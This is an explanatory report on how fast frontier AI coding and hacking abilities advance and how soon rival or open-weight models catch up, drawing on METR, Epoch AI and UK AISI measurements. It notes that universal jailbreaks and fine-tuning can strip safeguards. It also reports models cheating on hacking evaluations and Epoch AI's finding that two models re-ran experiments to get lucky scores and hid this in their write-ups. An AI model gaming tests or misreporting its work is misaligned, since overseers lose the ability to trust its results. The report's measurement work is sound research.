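# How fast frontier AI advances in coding and vulnerability discovery, and how soon others catch up

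## The expectation and the terms needed to test it

On 7 April 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that writes text and code and can work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic said it had no plans to make the model generally available. It judged the model to be better than all but the most skilled people at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them.

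Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. The partners were to search their own systems and widely used open-source code for vulnerabilities and fix those they found. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

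Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reason for the restriction. AI is advancing so quickly, the company wrote, that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and some of those who gain them may have no commitment to using them safely. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post published the same day, says that defenders should start securing the most important systems before similar models become broadly available. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers from such models in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random input until it crashes, but they worry about the transition.

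Some observers saw marketing in this. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared the announcement with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI held back that early text generator for fear of disinformation and spam, and the public then greeted its successors with enthusiasm. The article allowed that Anthropic's caution might be justified but found "elements of a publicity stunt" in it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the developer Simon Willison granted that calling a model too dangerous to release creates buzz but thought the caution warranted. The best evidence he cites comes from maintainers of the Linux kernel and the download tool curl, who have no stake in Anthropic and had reported that AI-written bug reports had recently turned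 from junk into real findings. Many of those bug reports presumably came from models that anyone could already use, so part of the ability was spreading before the announcement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found Mythos Preview a step up from earlier ones, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

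### Pace and lag

Anthropic put no number on "not long" in April, though it later spoke of 6 to 12 months. It based its April expectation on the rate of progress, but fast progress alone is not enough for the ability to spread soon. Other developers must also follow closely, and they could instead fall further behind while the leading models improve very fast.

The expectation depends on two quantities, the pace and the lag. The pace is how fast the frontier improves, where "frontier" means the most capable models that exist at a given date, released or not. The lag is the time between a leading model reaching some score on a test and a follower reaching the same score.

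The lag differs from the score gap, which is the difference between leader and follower on a single day. The score gap can grow while the lag stays the same. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the length of tasks the frontier can handle doubles every four months and followers are eight months behind. On any given day, the frontier can then handle tasks four times as long as followers can. If the doubling time drops to two months, the ratio rises to sixteen, but followers still reach today's frontier ability in eight months.

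Defenders need to know both the lag and the pace. The lag limits how long those with early access have to find and fix flaws before others can find the same ones. The pace determines how much stronger the defenders' own tools will be by then, and how soon a more capable model will uncover flaws that the last one missed, which defenders must again fix before others can find them.

One argument for a short lag is that hacking ability can arise without specific training. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to attack software, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. If that is right, a developer that catches up in coding will also gain much of the hacking ability, whether it wants to or not. Similarly, the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote in *GLM-5.3*, its published description of a summer 2026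 model, that hacking ability grew faster than it had expected as it scaled up the later stages of training. But developers have some control over this. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, said it had cut hacking data from a later model before releasing it, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A follower can therefore be close behind in coding and further behind in hacking, so the two lags need to be measured separately.

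### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. It is called a zero-day if the software's maintainers do not yet know about it. An exploit is a program or input that uses the flaw to make the software do what the attacker wants, such as giving the attacker control of the machine.

Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit. Carlini and colleagues thought that one flaw Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, would be hard to exploit. Models can also become good at finding flaws before they become good at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best generally available model in April, found serious flaws almost everywhere the team looked, but its success rate at building exploits unaided was close to zero. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the jump in exploit-building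 as one of the main reasons for restricting the release of Mythos Preview. A follower that matches Mythos Preview at finding flaws has therefore matched only part of what worried Anthropic.

A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. Publishing one protects users who install it, but attackers can also find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that many users have not yet patched. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it.

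Working backwards from a patch to an exploit used to be slow, specialised work. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites historical examples including WannaCry, the 2017 attack that struck 59 days after Microsoft's fix. It also cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 patched flaws took a month or more to exploit. The paper found that language models now shorten this step to hours in some cases.

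A head start in finding flaws doesn't protect users until someone has confirmed and reported each flaw and written a fix, and users have installed it. On the day of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days (90 plus 45) between reporting a flaw and publishing its details, so the details of a flaw it reported on 7 April could stay confidential until 20 August.

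Distributing fixes adds more time. Firefox updates itself, but for the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait between a fix appearing in public source code and its release to users was 19 days. On Windows computers under Microsoft's managed update service, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of devices, and the forced restart comes on day 11. Industrial control systems and medical devices take far longer. A lag of a few weeks would leave most of this work undone, while a year would be enough for much of it, except on equipment that its owners rarely update. Each published fix also gives attackers a hint, and they may need only a weaker model to use it.

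### Closed models, open weights and safeguards

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Customers use the model by sending requests to a service, so the developer can monitor, restrict or end their use. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

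Events in June 2026 showed the difference. On 9 June Anthropic put a successor to Mythos Preview on general sale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Three days later it suspended all access after the US government issued an export-control directive, and it later restored access. On 16 June Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The weights are a file of about 1.5 terabytes, and no directive can withdraw it once others have copied it.

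Safeguards are measures against misuse, including refusals that the developer trains into the model, filters on requests, monitoring and bans. Anthropic sold its June model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). With Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking and some other risky subjects, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers those instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards on Mythos 5 and provided it to Glasswing partners. It uses "Mythos-class" for this whole tier of models, which sits above its Opus line.

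Filters and monitoring run on the developer's computers, so they no longer apply once someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Refusals are trained into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can train them out. Safeguards on a closed model are imperfect too. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out every universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work as if the safeguards were absent, and the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test before the launch. Anthropic aimed to make such methods slow and costly enough for it to catch them before anyone used them at scale.

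Restricted access falls between general sale and secrecy: the model is closed, and only approved users can use it. The group of approved users has grown. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Glasswing, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and since October 2026 security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

### What counts as "elsewhere"

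"Proliferate" could refer to any of four events:

- another leading developer has a model of this ability in-house;
- a second developer offers one as a closed service;
- someone publishes the weights of one;
- attackers use one against real targets.

A developer has an ability in-house before releasing it, and the in-house date is usually hidden. The release date gives only the latest date by which the developer had the ability. When Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, for example, several partners had been using it for weeks, and OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had published a fix on 25 March for a flaw the model had found. A rival could have been at the same stage without outsiders knowing. Willison said on the day of the announcement that OpenAI had stronger models on the near horizon, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later.

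A second closed service gives more people access, but its developer can still apply safeguards. A developer loses that control when it releases the weights, usually some days after announcing the model. Z.ai's subscribers had GLM-5.2 three days before the weights came out, and the interval for Moonshot's Kimi K3 was eleven days. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners.

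Use by attackers is the hardest of these events to put a date on, because attackers seldom announce their tools. They may start well after the weights are public, since an attack also requires choosing targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. They may also start earlier, if someone gets round a closed model's safeguards or steals access to it. Anthropic's fear of careless or hostile users applies much more to the publication of weights and use by attackers than to a rival such as OpenAI catching up. The expectation can therefore be met in one sense within weeks but take months to be met in another.

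### The models and their dates

The dates for the two oldest models below come from the research group Epoch AI's catalogue entries, *Claude Opus 4.5* and *Claude Opus 4.6*. The date for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The announcement date for Kimi K3 comes from Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, and the release date for its weights comes from Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

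Three entries have less exact dates. GLM-5.3 launched no later than 17 August, when OpenAI's president responded to the launch. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was already in a public ranking on 23 October, the day Kimi K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's service. Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it just behind Fable 5.2 in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026). Anthropic had announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2".

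| Model | Developer | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 | Closed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | Closed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026 | Restricted |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | Closed |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 (suspended 12 June, later restored) | Closed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 (suspended 12 June, later restored) | Restricted |
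| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 13 June 2026; weights 16 June | Open-weight |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026; weights 27 July | Open-weight |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | By 17 August 2026; weights after two weeks of safety evaluation | Open-weight |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | By 23 October 2026 | Closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026; weights promised by 4 November | Open-weight |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | Closed |
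| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | Restricted |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Mid-November 2026 | Closed |

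## How fast coding ability has grown

Carlini and colleagues attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general gains in coding and reasoning. This section starts with coding because its record goes back much further than the record for hacking, which makes the pace of progress easier to measure. Coding ability is usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. These scores are hard to interpret because a rise from 60% to 80% may be a small step or a large one, and scores can barely rise once models solve nearly every task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, works around these problems by expressing ability as the time humans need for the tasks a model can complete, while Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale.

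### Ability as human working time

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR posts its results and explains the procedure on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR's tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For some tasks METR has no reliable human time, so it uses an expert's estimate.

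METR then gives the model the same tasks, along with software tools, and runs it six times on each. Reviewers look for runs in which the model satisfied the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them where necessary. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

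Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The values of h and β are those that best fit the model's successes and failures.

Suppose the fit gives h = 2 hours and β = 0.7. On a two-hour task, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is 1 / (1 + e^1.4), or about 20%. A half-hour task is two doublings shorter, and the chance is about 80%. This model's 80% horizon is therefore about half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

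The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a model runs. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance of solving every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

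METR calculates the doubling time from models that set a record when they were released. It plots their horizons against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line to the points. The doubling time is how long the line takes to rise by one doubling. Two models are enough for a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 5.3 times as long, or 2.4 doublings, which gives about 113 days per doubling.

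### What METR has measured

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the measurement with 228 tasks, up from 170. The doubling time since 2019 was still seven months, but it was 131 days for models since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for models since 2024.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
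|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

These are the January estimates. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, which changed them somewhat.

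The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to make the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that METR had to build much longer tasks. In the same month, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made in mid-January for the whole of 2026 already looked much too conservative. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours in at least some attempts.

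When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, could not find an upper limit to the model's ability, and gave up on a precise figure. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR thought the results were consistent with an advance roughly on trend, a much weaker claim than a measured time horizon.

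METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and tasks that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

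*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to account for uncertainty in the human times. METR often has only a few human attempts per task, and it ignores the failed ones. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variant, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number does not change their growth rate. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and make the doubling time wrong too.

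*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the time-horizon scale is uneven. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI, so a model can go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes far more. Frontier models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the unevenness probably explains part of the fast growth after 2023. The 113-day figure calculated above starts from a 60-minute horizon, beyond that range, so the growth in 2025 was real on this measure. The best-supported doubling time up to the end of 2025 is around four months.

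### One scale from many benchmarks

For 2026 the Epoch Capabilities Index is more informative, because Epoch AI can add new benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on old ones. The index assumes a curve of the same shape as METR's. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. METR gets the difficulty of a task by timing people, whereas Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from a large table of scores.

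The index can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, because other models that were tested on both link their results. Its units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 set at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model that scores 165 is not 10% more capable than one that scores 150. The index covers mathematics, science and general reasoning as well as coding.

| Model | Released | Index score |
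|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The older scores come from a table Epoch AI published in spring 2026, and the last two come from its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Bogaart and colleagues report that scores have risen faster since late 2024, when developers added reasoning to their models, so that a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Fable 5.2's score of 174 beat the previous record by five points and is above even this faster trend, as it stood before GPT-6 Astra, but they caution that it is "just one data point".

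The scores in the table also suggest an acceleration. The score rose by 8 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, then by 16 points in the six and a half months from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5.2. But Epoch AI gave a range of 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5, and if the true score were near the top of that range and the others were unchanged, the acceleration would disappear. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian method, which gives the probability that one model is better than another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 in October, but the method gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable. The new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so it does not explain the recent jump.

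### Tidy tasks and paid work

Both measures are limited because their tasks are tidier than most work, as METR acknowledges about its own. A real job depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with existing code, while METR's tasks contain everything needed, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. A maintainer may still send back code that passes every automatic test.

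*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts index scores into METR-style horizons and compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how long a task their own staff's AI tools can handle. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because the long horizons are extrapolations beyond anything METR had measured and the companies' tasks are of a different kind. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply. If that holds up, benchmarks overstate both the level of useful ability and how fast it is growing.

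In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and building interactive data tools. Each model had one attempt, with about as much information as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models did well on defined tasks such as coding and data analysis but fell short in designing experiments and interpreting results. None reliably met Epoch AI's standard. When Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models, and again none of the six met the standard.

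A pass mark of this kind can hide a lot of progress below it. The Remote Labor Index shows more of that progress because it measures the share of real paid freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the measure and reported 2.5% for the best agent. Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Many of the projects are in design, video or architecture rather than programming, and clients' briefs are seldom as neat as benchmark tasks. Agents still fail on most projects, but a sixteenfold rise in about a year suggests that progress is not confined to neatly defined tests.

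The objection also matters less for this report's question than for forecasts about whole professions. A program can usually check whether an exploit works, so finding and exploiting flaws resembles METR's tasks more closely than Epoch AI's office work does. That makes the estimates of faster progress more relevant here. The growth of time horizons for hacking is a separate measurement.

### AI in AI research

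Coding ability would grow faster than past trends suggest if AI models began to do much of the work of improving AI models. METR looked for this inside Anthropic in the second half of 2026 and published its report as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

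METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

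Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the doubling is an artefact of those low scores, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The data from public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress before and after it at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, because their scores continue the steeper climb. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones.

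METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

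Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz points out that the cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to state its conclusions, so the estimate deserves some trust as an outside body's judgment, but the published data support it only loosely.

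METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for such acceleration in July. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

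A small experiment is consistent with METR's estimate. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months after Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large gain for four months of progress, but the pilot tested only one task, in which researchers had a number to optimise.

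Models have done much worse at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for a new post-training technique, a way of improving a model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique from human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper describing that technique.

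GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain by a generous measure, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. It seems to have been copied from older methods. Fable 5's technique did not help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and hid or played this down in their write-ups. Fable 5's notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models whose training data probably included the paper, came closer to its result but still fell short.

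These findings can both be true because Epoch AI tested whether a model can carry a research project alone from idea to result, while Anthropic's researchers choose the directions and hand over the coding, experiments and tuning. Progress can double while people still supply most of the ideas. Dishonest write-ups reduce the benefit because someone has to check the work, but there is still a benefit when checking takes less effort than doing the task. METR's other tests show a similar division. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it did well at speeding up the training of a small language model. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations for its November update, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

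If METR's estimate is right and time horizons still relate to index scores as they did in the past, a doubling time of four months would have shortened to about two months at Anthropic. The factor of 1.4 for all developers together would shorten it to just under three months. No one has directly measured a doubling time that short on coding tasks.

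## How fast hacking ability has grown in controlled tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023, sometimes before their release. It began by questioning chatbots, then gave models self-contained hacking puzzles. As models improved, it also had them attack whole simulated networks.

### Narrow tasks and cyber ranges

The puzzles, which AISI calls narrow tasks, are capture-the-flag challenges, a format security specialists also use for contests and training. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness. The model has to find and exploit the weakness to get the flag. Scoring is simple because a model that produces the flag has normally broken in. But models sometimes cheat, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Any cheating that testers miss makes a model look more capable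 than it is.

AISI sorts these tasks into four levels of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In early 2024 the best models could barely do beginners' tasks, and before April 2025 no model could complete an expert task. A year later Mythos Preview completed expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

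Each narrow task tests one skill, such as attacking a web application or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Real attackers have to carry out dozens of connected steps across many machines, which can take skilled people days or weeks. To test how well models can do this, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack.

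AISI had two ranges in the spring of 2026. "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network. A full attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes "Cooling Tower" as a simulated industrial control system, a type of system that runs physical equipment.

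Both ranges are easier than most real targets. The model starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. The network has no human defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded from its first Mythos Preview results that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

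### From eight months to 4.7

AISI calculates doubling times from the narrow tasks alone, because it considers two ranges too few for a trend. It uses the same method that METR uses for coding. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It mostly reports the 80% horizon rather than METR's usual 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

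In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to every 4.7 months since the first reasoning models of late 2024. AISI's May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives both figures. At the earlier rate, the horizon grows almost threefold in a year; at the later rate, it grows almost sixfold.

AISI doesn't explain why the estimate fell so far, but its post rules out some explanations. The choice of success rate isn't the reason, because the November estimate was 8 months at both 50% and 80%. The limit on how much text models may read and write during a task probably isn't either, since AISI keeps it fixed so that results are comparable over time. New models came out between the two estimates, including Claude Opus 4.6 in early February, but no single model accounts for the change. When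 AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The starting date may matter more. The February estimate covers only the period since late 2024. If the November estimate started earlier, it included years of slower progress, and part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of period.

An estimate from June 2025 also suggests that fast growth began before AISI's figures showed it. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes earlier work that applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks and found a doubling time of roughly five months. The best models at the time had a 50% horizon of six minutes. The doubling time is a rough estimate because Peters gave each model a single attempt per task, but it is much closer to AISI's February figure than to its November one.

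AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for hacking ability is close to the pace in coding. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. This similarity fits Anthropic's account of hacking skill as a by-product of general progress. The two measurements overlap somewhat because METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, but AISI built its own tasks and timed its own experts.

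### Above the trend

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends implied. If the horizon had kept doubling every 4.7 months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, a model announced in April 2026 would have had an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes. But Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six.

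Neither result gives a reliable new horizon. The longest task in the collection takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could not measure how quickly the models' success rate would fall on longer ones. It also had few human timings for the six longest tasks, which may happen to be easy for AI. The data are enough to conclude that both models' horizons were far above 40 minutes, but not to give a precise figure. In May AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

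Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one scale similar to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can build exploits. Scores on the combined scale had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

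Epoch AI's result looks more like a large jump by one developer and a smaller one by another than a shift by all developers to a faster trend in April. If all of them had shifted, GPT-5.5 should have been at least as far ahead as Mythos Preview, since it came out later. AISI's narrow tasks could not have shown this difference, because both models scored close to the maximum.

Which of the two models does better also depends on the test. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, which test isolated skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). It did slightly worse on The Last Ones, which tests how reliably a model can carry out a long attack.

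### An independent estimate and the effect of the budget

Lyptus Research carried out a separate study with 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports that the time horizon in this study had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. The horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. That is about eight and a half doublings in seven years, or one every ten months, which is consistent with the long-run figure.

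The same data thus give two quite different doubling times depending on the start date, which makes a similar effect in AISI's estimates more plausible. For recent models, Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months is longer than AISI's 4.7, but the gap is small given how much the studies differ. They used different tasks, Lyptus measured the horizon at 50% success rather than 80%, and its figures stop before Mythos Preview.

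Lyptus found a much larger effect when it changed the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write while attempting a task. Models process text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, an increase that large would take about ten months of progress.

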